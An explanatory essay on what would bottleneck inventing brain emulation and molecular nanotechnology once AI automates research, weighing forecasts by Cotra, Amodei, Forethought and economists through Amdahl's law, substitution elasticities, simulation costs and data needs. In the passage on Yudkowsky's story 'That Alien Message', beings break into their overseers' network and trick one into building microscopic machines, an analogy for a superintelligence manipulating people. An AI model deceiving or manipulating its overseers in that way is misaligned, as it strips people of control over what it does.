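# What would limit the speed of inventing brain emulation, nanotechnology and similar technologies after advanced AI

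## The claim that new technologies will quickly follow advanced AI

Whole-brain emulation is a computer model of one particular brain, detailed enough to behave as that brain would. Molecular nanotechnology is machinery that builds products by placing atoms or molecules in chosen positions. Nobody has built either, but some writers on AI expect such technologies to appear within a few years after AI systems can do research without people. Whether they are right depends on what limits the pace of invention once capable researchers are no longer scarce.

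Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, imagines a vast population of superhuman AI agents that invent much faster than humans could and also develop their own successors. She thinks that a year or two into this process, they would probably have "truly sci-fi technologies like near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology". *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (Denain and Ho, 2026) quotes the passage as an example of a claim that anyone who follows AI will eventually encounter. The essay appeared in July 2026 in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, but its views are the writers' own.

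A forecast of "a year or two" depends on when the count starts. In a 2026 post in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes three thresholds that AI can cross in any sector of the economy. At "adequacy", AI can just barely keep the sector going without people. At "parity", removing the AIs would slow progress more than removing the people. At "supremacy", output would rise if the people left, as in chess, where a human partner now makes a computer play worse. Her best guess is that AI research will reach adequacy within a couple of years (she would not be entirely shocked to learn that it already has), parity perhaps two years later, and supremacy within one more year. On that timeline, starting the count at supremacy instead of parity makes the forecast date for nanotechnology up to a year later.

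Her post also covers the chips, factories and power plants needed to produce AI. She expects progress there to depend mainly on putting AI in enough places and manufacturing enough robots for it to operate. Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, goes further and imagines a population of AIs that could maintain and copy itself if every human died. Its hardware might eventually be microscopic machines, similar to bacteria, that copy themselves within hours from common elements such as carbon and oxygen. Cotra thinks a self-sufficient population could exist within five years and more likely than not will within ten. The journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks it may never exist. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, he and Cotra argue over the shortcomings of current robots and over tacit knowledge, meaning skills that workers have but nobody has written down.

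### Better AI and faster invention

Denain and Ho separate two claims in Cotra's forecast. The first is that AIs will far surpass human experts soon after AI research is fully automated. The second is that enough of these AIs could then build the technologies in a couple of years. The second claim assumes that the main bottleneck in invention is a shortage of extremely able workers.

They find the claim about AI progress quite plausible. They put it more cautiously by saying that the known bottlenecks do not clearly look strong enough to prevent it. The reasoning depends on a feedback loop, which 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* reduces to a single test of whether doubling research effort on AI algorithms, with the same number of chips, at least doubles the algorithms' quality. If it does, the same chips can then do twice as much AI research,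 which doubles the effort again, and so on until the process meets some other limit. If doubling the effort makes the algorithms only 1.5 times as good, effort grows by a factor of 1.5 in the next round and about 1.27 in the round after that, and eventually levels off at roughly five times its starting level.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, conclude from the empirical evidence that the feedback from AI improving AI software could overcome diminishing returns, the tendency of each further improvement to take more effort than the last. This evidence comes from past research by people, so applying it to AI researchers is an extrapolation. It also concerns software, which can be changed and tested inside a data centre, whereas a machine that places atoms has to be built before anyone can test it.

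Denain and Ho are much less sure that AIs could quickly build such things, mostly because so few people have examined the claim. The time needed must vary with the technology, since a nuclear weapon is harder to make than an axe, whoever makes it. Yet existing work tends to measure something else. Economists estimate how AI would affect GDP growth, but a hundredfold rise in GDP would not settle whether anyone could upload a brain. Others cite fruit flies, whose numbers can double in days, as evidence that physical things can multiply quickly, but the comparison may not hold for machines. Exploratory engineering comes closest. It uses known physics to work out whether a technology that nobody can yet build is possible and by what route, but it usually includes no explicit assumption about AI. Denain and Ho could name only one public study that does, Damon Binder's work on energy production.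 They call for more studies that specify a technology and a set of AI abilities and then estimate the time needed. Cotra may be right about the year or two, but according to Denain and Ho, hardly anyone has done the calculation that would support it.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, gives a detailed version of a more general argument. Human research effort worldwide grows by less than 5% a year. The computing power available for running AI grows by a factor of about 2.5 a year, and the efficiency with which AI models use it grows by a factor of about ten. Together, these allow the number of AI researchers at a given level of ability to grow about 25-fold each year. If these trends last until AI contributes as much research effort as people do, total research effort will then grow at an unprecedented rate, and the paper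 concludes that a century of technological progress would fit into less than ten years. If the century after 1925 had passed at that speed, the first nonstop flight across the Pacific would have taken place in late 1925, and people would have first walked on the moon in mid-1929.

The number of researchers is only an input to progress, and the same paper predicts that some fields would speed up more than others. Fields that can advance by reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics and computational biology, would speed up most. Fields that need slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development and high-energy physics, would speed up less. Human decision-making would speed up even less, roughly as if people had lived through the past hundred years awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Brain emulation and nanotechnology both involve a lot of laboratory work, so the average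 speedup across all of science is a poor guide to how quickly either would be developed.

*The future will be weirder than that*, an essay on what AI means for animal activists, quotes an analogy from Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project. To convey life beside AIs that think a hundred times faster than people, he asks the reader to imagine living in England from 1520 to 2020 while experiencing time a hundred times more slowly than everyone else, so that the five centuries seem to take five years. The analogy conveys bewilderment well, but as a forecast it assumes the point in dispute, that physical work would speed up as much as thinking, because England's ships, harvests and laboratories all speed up too. If only the AI's thinking were a hundred times faster, a chemical reaction that lasts a day would feel to it like more than three months of waiting.

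### The technologies and the AI assumed

In the forecasts discussed here, "nanotechnology" means using machines to put particular atoms or molecules where a design requires them, which proponents also call atomically precise manufacturing. This is much more demanding than making the coatings, powders and other products with very small features that the word includes in everyday use, many of which factories already make. Whole-brain emulation, or brain uploading, means reproducing one individual brain, which excludes even realistic models of typical brain tissue, as well as AI that borrows ideas from neuroscience.

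The AI in these forecasts also needs a definition, and the term "artificial general intelligence" no longer helps much. Cotra told 80,000 Hours about a panel in New York where the moderator asked whether AIs that can do everything humans can do were more likely than not by 2030. Seven or eight people raised their hands, but Cotra did not, although she herself expects advanced AI soon. She took this as a sign that people had weakened the term's meaning.

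It is more useful to distinguish two levels of ability. Top-expert AI is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks; the AI Futures Project calls it "Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI". Superintelligence is far better than the best humans at all cognitive tasks. CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* quotes a petition from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute with a nearly identical definition. Neither definition specifies how many AIs there are or how fast they run, but estimates of calendar time, the time that passes in the outside world, depend on both.

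The lower level is useful because people can reason about it. Nobody can predict in detail what a superintelligence would think of, so Denain and Ho suggest asking what a billion AIs as capable as top experts could build. If they could produce molecular nanotechnology within a few years, then a billion smarter AIs surely could as well. If the expert-level AIs would need thirty years, a superintelligence might still find a faster route, but anyone who expects this would have to explain what the extra intelligence contributes.

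AI already does a substantial amount of research work. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes it as increasingly integral to research at the leading AI companies, and Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #190* reports that OpenAI released solutions to hundreds of mathematics problems in the autumn of 2026. Christiano's judgement, in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), is that gains will become much faster within a year or two as AI begins to automate AI research the way it has already automated mathematics. The periods forecast for developing nanotechnology and brain emulation begin only once top-expert AI or superintelligence exists, and both would be much more capable than these systems.

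### Four milestones

Words like "develop" and "invent" can refer to any of four achievements, and years may separate one from the next.

| Milestone | Molecular nanotechnology | Whole-brain emulation |
|---|---|---|
| Sound design | Plans for a machine, and for every step of building it, that agree with known physics and chemistry | A worked-out method for recording a brain and turning the record into a running model |
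| First working prototype | One device that places atoms to order and completes a simple product | One emulation that demonstrably behaves as the original brain did |
| Reliable production | Machines that make useful products in quantity, at a known cost and error rate | A process that succeeds with one brain after another, at a known cost |
| Wide use | Industries and households depend on the products | Many people choose emulation, and the law has a place for it |

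The history of spaceflight shows how long a technology can take to arrive after someone has correctly worked out the idea. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky derived an equation for the motion of a rocket and used it to argue that liquid fuels could drive one fast enough for space travel, while gunpowder could not. The first rocket reached space 41 years later. Arthur C. Clarke proposed three satellites in fixed positions above the equator that would relay radio, television and telephone signals around the world, about 19 years before satellites did this reliably. Epoch AI's essay uses both cases to show that people can sometimes work out a future technology correctly in advance, and acknowledges that it picked successes. The delays were partly due to further design work, which AI could presumably speed up, and partly due to the need for engines, test flights and money, but the dates alone don't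 show how much of the delay each caused.

Cotra's forecast most naturally refers to a prototype, perhaps to production, whereas much of the best-known scepticism concerns wide use. In Cotra and Narayanan's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra takes up the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan's idea that the outside world limits the speed of AI progress. The makers of a self-driving car or a travel-booking agent have to see it fail in real conditions before they can correct it. This takes time, and people may not want to be the test subjects. In his keynote of July 2026, published as AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan treats self-improving AI as a serious possibility but denies that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. Even if he is right, a working nanotechnology prototype could still appear within two years,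 since a single laboratory could build one without needing customers.

Cotra's reply to worries about delay is also limited in scope. In Planned Obsolescence, she doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay the adoption of AI within the AI industry by more than a couple of years once the abilities exist, because the industry faces little consumer regulation and is eager to automate itself. She calls this an open research problem. Her reasoning is fair for chip design but carries over poorly to brain emulation, which requires a person's brain.

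### The kinds of limit

Faster thinking shortens only some parts of a project, and four other kinds of delay limit the speed of the whole. Some steps cannot begin until others finish, so adding workers does not shorten the sequence. Experiments take as long as the reaction, tissue growth or wear being studied, and some must be repeated many times before anyone can trust the result. Projects also need equipment and energy, and building instruments, factories and power plants takes materials, labour and time. Finally, regulators, courts, ethics committees and other institutions deliberate at human speed, and they may also decide that a technology should wait.

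## Why faster thinking does not speed up a whole project equally

How much these delays slow a project depends on how much of its time they take up. The standard way to calculate this is Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, who pointed out in the 1960s that speeding up one part of a machine helps only with the work that part does. The formula works just as well for a research programme.

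Suppose a project takes a time T. A share p of that time goes on work that AI makes s times faster, and the remaining share, 1 − p, goes on work that takes as long as ever. The faster work now takes pT/s, while the rest still takes (1 − p)T. Dividing the old total by the new one removes T and leaves:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

However large s becomes, the speed-up never exceeds 1/(1 − p).

Imagine a programme that would take human researchers 20 years. Thinking, which includes design, calculation and the analysis of results, takes 14 of those years. The other six are spent waiting while reactions run, tissue grows or parts wear out. Here p is 0.7. AI that thinks 100 times faster cuts the 14 years of thinking to 0.14 years, or about seven weeks, but the six years of waiting remain. The programme takes 6.14 years, a speed-up of about 3.3. Making the AI ten times faster again saves only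 another 46 days. Halving the waiting instead saves three years, for a total of 3.14 years and a speed-up of about 6.4.

| Speed of thinking | 6 years of waiting | 3 years of waiting | 0.6 years of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times human | 7.4 years (2.7×) | 4.4 years (4.5×) | 2.0 years (10×) |
| 100 times human | 6.14 years (3.3×) | 3.14 years (6.4×) | 0.74 years (27×) |
| 1,000 times human | 6.01 years (3.3×) | 3.01 years (6.6×) | 0.61 years (33×) |

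Halving the waiting would have shortened the human team's programme only from 20 years to 17. Once thinking is 100 times faster, waiting makes up 98% of the total time, so halving it cuts the total almost in half. The calculation also assumes that researchers do no thinking while an experiment runs. Any thinking they do during that time adds nothing to the length of the programme, so speeding it up saves no time.

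### Faster, more and better AIs

AI can add to research effort through speed, numbers or quality. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei assumes all three. His "powerful AI" consists of millions of copies that work at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, each smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. The three advantages have different effects on a serial step, one that must finish before the next can begin.

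Faster AIs shorten serial steps that consist of thinking. At 100 times human speed, a calculation that would take one person a year takes less than four days, but an experiment that has to run for a year still takes a year.

More AIs do not shorten a serial step of either kind. They help when the work can be divided, for example by examining a million designs at once or by trying ten routes to the same goal and using whichever succeeds first. In a laboratory, ten routes need ten sets of equipment. If the second experiment depends on the result of the first, even the billion expert-level AIs that Denain and Ho imagine have to wait for that result. Trammell and Korinek (2023) reach a similar conclusion about research in general in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of economic models. Automating research may accelerate growth if the work can proceed in parallel, but growth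 could stay bounded if basic constraints on the research process persist.

Better AIs can reduce the number of steps. Suppose the six years of waiting in the example consist of four 18-month experiments, each based on the last one's results. A researcher who learned enough from each experiment to need only two would wait three years instead. Amodei suggests in a footnote that AI might choose experiments more cleverly and learn more from the first round, so that the second could concentrate on the key questions. Better AIs may also notice an opportunity sooner. The gene-editing method CRISPR uses part of the bacterial immune system. Biologists had known of that part since the 1980s, but by Amodei's account it took them another 25 years to realise they could use it for editing. They spent some of that time on laboratory work to find out what CRISPR does in bacteria, so insight alone would not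 have saved all 25 years.

### Complementary tasks and weak links

Economists have a more general version of Amdahl's law, in which more of one input can make up for a shortage of another. They measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage by which users change the ratio of two inputs when the inputs' relative price changes by one percent. It is high for two brands of petrol and low for planes and pilots. When it is below one, the inputs are complements, and the scarcer one limits the result.

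For the 20-year programme, let T stand for the rate at which researchers get through thinking tasks and W for the rate at which they get through experiments, with both equal to 1 before AI arrives. If σ is the elasticity and r = (σ − 1)/σ, then

rate of progress = (0.7 × T^r + 0.3 × W^r)^(1/r)

Raising T to 100 and leaving W at 1 gives very different answers for different elasticities.

| Elasticity of substitution | Speed-up with thinking 100 times faster | Limit with infinitely fast thinking |
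|---|---|---|
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 70 | none |
| 2 | 53 | none |
| 1 | 25 | none |
| 2/3 | 7.3 | 11.1 |
| 1/2 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 1/3 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 1 | 1 |

Benjamin Jones points out in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025) that an elasticity (σ) of one half reproduces Amdahl's law. At that value the formula becomes a weighted harmonic mean, the result of adding up the times that successive steps take. Whenever σ is below one, there is a ceiling on how much faster thinking can speed up the whole project, whereas at one or above, enough thinking could eventually make up for any shortage of experiments. So if one forecaster expects a hundred years of progress in one year and another expects it in thirty, they may agree about how fast AI thinks and disagree only about σ.

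In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) calls the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links". Desktop computer users now have 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, but nobody has become 100 million times more productive, because a person must still decide which calculation to run and which hypothesis to test. In the model from *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), if every task but one were infinitely productive, total output would equal the output of the remaining task.

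The transistor example is weaker evidence than it appears about AI that matches top experts, because such AI would by definition choose calculations and hypotheses at least as well as the best people. The remaining weak links would be physical or institutional, and the history of computers gives little indication of how much they would slow progress.

Benjamin Jones cites a study he wrote with Mohammad Ahmadpoor that estimated the elasticity in hundreds of scientific and technical fields. It was below one in every field, with a median of about one half. But the study compared people with different abilities and did not vary how much of the work machines did, so its results may not apply to a laboratory run by AI.

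Unlike Amdahl's law, his own model lets research managers move their money. Suppose a third of a research budget goes on tasks that machines do, and the elasticity is one half. If the machines became infinitely productive at those tasks, research would speed up by a factor of 1.5 under a fixed division of effort. Managers could then spend the machine budget on people, which would raise the speed-up by another factor of 1.5, to 2.25. This helps when money can buy more of the remaining work, but it would not make a chemical reaction run faster.

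In the same model, the range of tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does them. If infinitely productive AI took over a quarter of the tasks that human researchers now do, progress per dollar would rise at most fourfold. If it took over 90% of them, the maximum would be 225-fold. Jones therefore expects the same uneven speed-up across fields as Forethought does, and thinks drug development might gain only modestly even from superintelligence.

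Forecasts for whole economies predict much slower change than most forecasts for particular inventions. A preliminary draft by Jones and Tonetti finds that if AI continues the historical pattern of automation, economic growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy instead automates as the computer industry did, growth explodes, but not until around 2060. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes most of the disagreement between economists and AI optimists to weak links, the slow tasks that limit the output of the whole. The two groups also disagree about when automation will come. Bayesian Investor expects it earlier than Charles Jones does, and so predicts in *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) that growth will reach at least 30% a year by 2040, against 13% in Jones's fastest scenario.

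Benjamin Jones observes that bottlenecks slow research within each field, and that the fields that advance slowly then hold back the whole economy. A project to build one nanotechnology prototype faces only the bottlenecks in the work it requires, so it could move faster than these growth figures suggest.

### Marginal returns to intelligence

Amodei approaches the same problem without choosing an elasticity. Economists use the marginal return to labour or capital to mean the extra output from one more unit of it. He proposes that in an age of advanced AI people should also consider the "marginal returns to intelligence", by asking how much being smarter helps with each task, and how soon. He rejects both the idea that powerful AI would transform the world within days and the idea that it would add very little.

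He lists five factors that limit what intelligence can do, or that it needs alongside it:

- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells, animals and hardware have their own pace, and many experiments must follow one another.
- **The need for data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them.
- **Intrinsic complexity.** Small errors grow so quickly in a chaotic system that even a vast increase in computing power would extend a prediction only slightly.
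- **Constraints from humans.** Laws, habits and the behaviour of governments limit what anyone can do, and AI that respects people would keep within such limits.
- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, for example, and erasing a bit of information takes a minimum of energy.

Amodei then applies the list to biology, where he thinks roughly one major discovery a year, usually a new tool for measuring cells or intervening in them, drives more than half of progress. A small number of researchers make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly and often on small budgets, which suggests to him that skill matters more than lengthy experiments or money. Most of the discoveries do not depend on one another, so many AIs could work on them at the same time. He guesses that powerful AI would make them at least ten times as often, compressing the next 50 to 100 years of biological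 progress into 5 to 10.

Amodei is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years but very sceptical of 100 years in one, even though both would be speed-ups of about a hundredfold or more. The difference comes from a fixed delay. He estimates that a drug that works very well might need about a year from start to finish, and that AI would still need a few tries. Ten years leaves time for several tries, and any number of drugs can be tested in parallel, but a series of tries for even one drug would take more than a year.

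Amodei worked as a biologist and neuroscientist before he led an AI company, and he calls his predictions guesses. The evidence for the tenfold figure comes mostly from successful discoveries that, in hindsight, someone could have made sooner. Equally promising ideas that failed leave no such record. Despite his optimism about biology, Amodei thinks technical and social obstacles probably put mind uploading outside the 5-to-10-year period, even with powerful AI, though he considers it almost certainly possible in principle.

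### The progress multiplier and diminishing returns

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario about the arrival of superintelligence, measures acceleration with an "AI R&D progress multiplier", which is the pace of research with AI divided by the pace without it. With a multiplier of 1.5, a company makes as much progress in a week as it would make in a week and a half without AI. The multiplier takes the time spent on experiments into account, so it corresponds to the overall speed-up in Amdahl's law and not to s, the speed of thinking. At one point, the leading company in the scenario uses 6% of its computing power to run 250,000 copies of an AI researcher and 25% for experiments, and its multiplier is 10.

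The distinction matters when anyone applies the number to another field. A multiplier of 100 would finish the 20-year programme in 73 days, which is impossible at any speed of thinking if the plan still includes six years of waiting. A hundredfold multiplier is possible only if the steps that AI cannot shorten take up less than 1% of the original time, which is more plausible for software than for work with living tissue.

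The multiplier also covers only improvements in algorithms, the methods that turn computing power into capable AI. These account for about half of ordinary AI progress. The other half comes from using more computing power, which keeps growing at its normal rate in the scenario. A tenfold multiplier on algorithms therefore speeds up total progress only about fivefold. Amdahl's law would give a smaller speedup, 1.8 times, if half the work went ten times faster, because it applies to steps that have to be finished one after another, whereas better algorithms and more computing power contribute separately to the same total.

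Diminishing returns limit how long a high multiplier can last. Kokotajlo and colleagues illustrate this with the cost of training an AI model as capable as GPT-4, which they suppose has halved every year. With a multiplier of 100, it would halve every 3.65 days, but perhaps only five to ten times before levelling off. AI would then take 18 to 37 days to meet the diminishing returns and physical limits that human researchers would have met after 5 to 10 more years. Ten halvings would still cut the cost to about a thousandth, so the burst could matter a great deal even though the hundredfold pace would not last.

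Benjamin Jones describes diminishing returns with a parameter, φ, which measures how past progress affects the difficulty of further progress. When φ is zero, a given research effort adds the same absolute amount each year. If AI increases that effort tenfold, the percentage rate of improvement also rises tenfold at first, but it falls back to its original level by the time the technology is ten times better. Jones cites evidence that φ is below one for both economic growth and the improvement of computer chips, so a single jump in AI's abilities would speed up either of them more at first than later.

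This decline matters for a specific invention only if it starts before the invention is within reach. A nanotechnology prototype requires enough progress in chemistry to design and build one machine, not continued improvement at the same percentage rate. If human researchers would have made that progress in the next ten years, the burst would include the necessary research, but building and testing the machine would still take time.

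### Redesigning the project

The main reply to these calculations is that capable AI would not follow the human plan. The 20-year programme includes six years of waiting because people designed it, and for them thinking is slow and expensive. A human team would run an 18-month experiment to avoid 50 years of calculation. For AI that thinks 100 times faster, that calculation takes six months. If the calculation made one of the four experiments unnecessary, the programme would finish after 5.14 years instead of 6.14, even though it would include 64 years of human-speed thinking instead of 14. Amdahl's law doesn't account for this saving because it assumes a fixed list of steps.

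Amodei thinks other factors would hold intelligence back heavily at first, but that it would increasingly find ways around them, for instance by developing cell cultures that answer questions for which biologists now need live animals. Economic models can accommodate this too. Jones and Tonetti treat tilling the soil as one task that farmers have performed first by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a satellite-guided tractor, so a task can speed up greatly while remaining in the model. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* goes further and doubts that anyone can be confident that most of Amodei's bottlenecks are unavoidable.

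That doubt is reasonable, but to justify a shorter forecast, someone who expects AI to avoid a slow step still needs to say what would replace it and how long the replacement would take to build and check. In particle physics, for example, if the missing data can come only from a larger accelerator, AI helps mainly by getting the accelerator built sooner, and how much sooner depends on how fast construction can go.

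The fixed-share formula is therefore most misleading when the waiting comes from how people chose to work. They may have run experiments one at a time to save money, waited for a turn on a shared instrument, or tested what a good enough theory could have predicted. The formula is most reliable when every known method requires the same slow process, such as growing an animal to adulthood or finding out whether a material lasts five years in use.

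If the original plan would work, AI could always follow it, so 6.14 years is an upper estimate. Nobody has yet shown that a complete plan for brain emulation or molecular nanotechnology would work. An estimate of their waiting time could be too high if AI finds a shorter route, or too low if the list leaves out experiments that nobody yet knows are necessary.

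## How far simulation and better reasoning can replace experiments

If AI could work out the result of an experiment without running it, research would involve much less waiting. AI might do this by reasoning from existing measurements or by simulating the experiment on a computer. Writers on AI disagree about how many experiments either method could replace.

### Learning from very little data

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, argued in his 2008 short story *That Alien Message* that a superintelligence would need hardly any data. In the story, the average human IQ is 140. Stars begin to brighten and dim, one each second, and after about six weeks people have recorded a grid of roughly four million bits. They study it for ten years until another grid arrives. By comparing the two, physicists work out that they are seeing pictures of moving objects in a universe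 with its own laws, and from a third grid they learn how the objects accelerate. The senders are slow and not very bright. People eventually get into the senders' computer network, read their physics papers, spend about a century solving the senders' equivalent of protein folding, and trick one of them into mixing ingredients that assemble into microscopic machines.

Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein used evidence very inefficiently. He claims that a superintelligence with a webcam would have thought of general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple, though perhaps not as the leading hypothesis. He assumes that the laws of physics are simple enough to think of in advance, just as Bernhard Riemann invented the geometry that Einstein later used. He also argues from probability theory that one bit of data can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities,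 so 20 perfectly informative bits could pick one hypothesis out of a million. A webcam frame contains millions of bits, and scientists extract far less than that from what they see.

A computational physicist who blogs as titotal replies that most of those bits repeat one another or have no bearing on the question. Once 20 frames have shown that an apple accelerates steadily, the 21st adds almost nothing. The same frames also fit many theories, such as that the ground pulls on everything equally or that the camera is inside an accelerating spaceship. Masses attract each other, but the attraction between two apples is billions of times weaker than the push of a gentle breeze. Two apples falling side by side therefore do not visibly approach each other, which looks like evidence against the attraction. Henry Cavendish needed a 160 kg ball, a very sensitive balance and an enclosure to keep out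 the wind to measure the attraction between objects in a laboratory. Evidence that favoured Einstein's theory of gravity over Newton's was just as hard to get. One piece of it, a discrepancy in Mercury's orbit, amounts to about a hundredth of a degree per century.

The rule for updating probabilities shows why more frames would not help. For two theories, A and B:

odds after the data = odds before the data × (probability of the data if A is true / probability of the data if B is true)

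If both theories predict the same frames, the fraction equals one, so even a billion frames would not change the odds. A superintelligence could still prefer the simpler theory, and might be right, but it would need a different kind of observation to confirm that.

Yudkowsky accepts the principle, writing that a bit carries no information about anything it is completely uncorrelated with. He claims only that the AI would be considering general relativity, while Titotal argues against the stronger claim that the AI would think general relativity fairly likely. They could therefore both be right. A good enough thinker might need little data to come up with the correct theory, but still need the right data to tell it from its rivals. An inventor usually needs to do both, because any wrong theory not yet ruled out could lead to a machine that fails.

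Real AI would start with the whole scientific literature, as titotal acknowledges. Even the people in Yudkowsky's story learn a great deal from the aliens' published experiments and have to use the aliens' laboratories. A technology's need for new experiments depends on whether existing records already contain the missing facts. Physicists have known the laws relevant to chemistry since the 1920s, and much of the difficulty is calculating what follows from them. For brain emulation, some of the missing facts are about how one person's neurons connect, which nobody can deduce without examining that person's brain.

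### What an accurate simulation costs

In principle, chemists could predict almost any reaction by solving the Schrödinger equation, the basic equation of quantum mechanics, for the electrons and atomic nuclei involved. But electrons repel one another, so each one's behaviour depends on all the others. An exact calculation therefore has to consider every way of distributing the electrons among the orbitals, the states a single electron can occupy.

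A water molecule has ten electrons, five of each spin. With a small standard set of 24 orbitals, there are 42,504 ways to place the five electrons of one spin and as many for the other five, which gives about 1.8 billion combinations. Storing one number for each combination takes about 14 gigabytes, which a good laptop can hold. Two water molecules have 20 electrons and 48 orbitals, which gives 4.3 × 10^19 combinations and would take about 340 billion gigabytes. Three molecules have 1.3 × 10^30 combinations. Symmetry and other shortcuts reduce these numbers, but even a computer with a million times the laptop's memory would hold a tiny fraction of the data for two molecules.

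Chemists therefore use approximations. The version of coupled cluster that they often treat as the standard for accuracy includes only the most important ways electrons affect one another. Density functional theory (DFT) works with the overall density of electrons. A machine-learned potential is a model trained on the results of such calculations to estimate the energy of a group of atoms directly from their positions. The table shows how the computing time for the usual form of each method grows, starting from a calculation that takes an hour.

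| Method | Cost grows with | Time for a system 10 times as large | Increase in size with a million times the computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coupled cluster | the seventh power of size | 1,140 years | 7 times |
| Density functional theory | the third power | 42 days | 100 times |
| Machine-learned potential | size itself | 10 hours | a million times |

An AI company with vastly more chips could thus apply the most accurate of these methods only to somewhat larger molecules. Better algorithms might help more. Chemists already have versions of coupled cluster that neglect most of the interaction between distant electrons, and for many large molecules their computing time grows much more slowly with molecular size. Quantum computers may eventually handle some cases that ordinary computers can't. AI could presumably speed up work on both, so the limits in the table apply only to current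 methods.

The methods that need less computation are also less accurate. Density functional theory (DFT) would be exact if anyone knew the right formula for one part of the energy, but nobody does, and each substitute has its own biases. A popular one, PBE, makes chemical bonds too weak, so Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues had to correct the crystal dimensions they calculated with it in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (2023). A machine-learned potential trained on DFT results copies these biases and adds errors of its own. *A Survey of AI for Materials Science* (2025) describes one, MatterSim, that was trained on more than 17 million DFT calculations and has energy errors below 0.05 electronvolts per atom.

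That is impressive for such a fast method, but the errors add up. In a system of 1,000 atoms, an error of 0.05 electronvolts per atom adds up to 50 electronvolts if the errors all have the same sign, and to about 1.6 if they are random. Breaking a typical carbon-carbon bond takes about 3.6 electronvolts. Much of the error cancels when a chemist compares two similar structures, but less cancels when bonds break and form. Reaction rates are also very sensitive to energy. At room temperature, an error of 0.05 electronvolts in the energy barrier to a reaction changes the predicted rate sevenfold, and an error of 0.2 changes it more than 2,000-fold.

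Simulations have serial steps too. To follow moving atoms, a computer has to recalculate the forces on them about once per femtosecond (a millionth of a billionth of a second) of simulated time, and each step starts from the result of the last. A computer running a million steps a second would take about 32 years to simulate one second. Chemists have methods for skipping ahead to rare events, but these work best when someone already knows which events to look for. For a slow reaction, running the experiment can be faster than simulating it.

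Engineers can still design a machine by simulation. They can choose a design with margins wide enough that it would work even if every calculated energy were somewhat wrong, and save the most compute-intensive calculations for the few places where small errors matter. Simulation then reduces the number of prototypes, but someone has to build at least one to learn whether the margins were wide enough.

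Materials science already has far more predictions than tests. GNoME, a Google DeepMind system, identified over 2.2 million new crystal structures that its calculations classed as stable. According to *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), Cheetham and Seshadri found little evidence that the candidates were new, credible and useful all at once. *Human and LLM Collaboration for Accelerated Materials Synthesis and Discovery* (2026) reports that materials are predicted orders of magnitude faster than laboratories make them, and that automation has not considerably changed the rate of production. Published recipes often leave out important details, and for some materials nobody knows what those details are. *Beyond Structure* (2026) cites an earlier commentary which found that chemists had made only about 2% of more than 50,000 materials proposed by surveys using density functional theory.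 Some of the rest may never have been tried, so they weren't necessarily wrong predictions.

### Protein structure prediction

Computation has replaced experiments most successfully in finding the shapes of proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids that usually folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what it does. For decades biologists measured these shapes, most often by growing a crystal of the protein and passing X-rays through it, which could take months or years for one protein. In 2020, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted most of the shapes in a blind test about as accurately as laboratories could measure them, and by 2022 the company had released predictions for more than 200 million proteins. Biologists can now often get a good enough prediction of a protein's shape from a database in seconds.

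AlphaFold predicts these shapes from patterns in existing data rather than from the laws of physics. DeepMind trained it on about 170,000 measured structures from the Protein Data Bank, which biologists had been filling since 1971, and it also uses the genetic sequences of related proteins from many species. Brad Ringeisen, director of the Innovative Genomics Institute in California, said in Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* that a "highly curated, highly relevant, expansive dataset" had made AlphaFold possible. He worries that researchers elsewhere will save money by training AI on whatever data they can find instead of collecting better data first.

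Both sides of the dispute about data can cite AlphaFold. The measured protein structures it learned from contained general patterns that no human had managed to turn into reliable predictions, much as Yudkowsky would expect. Perhaps a better learner could have found the patterns from 10,000 structures, or without any. In 2011, researchers at D. E. Shaw Research used a purpose-built supercomputer to simulate the folding of twelve small proteins from general rules about the forces between atoms. But those proteins fold unusually quickly, and earlier researchers had adjusted the rules to fit measurements. Nobody has matched AlphaFold's accuracy across a wide range of proteins without a lot of experimental data.

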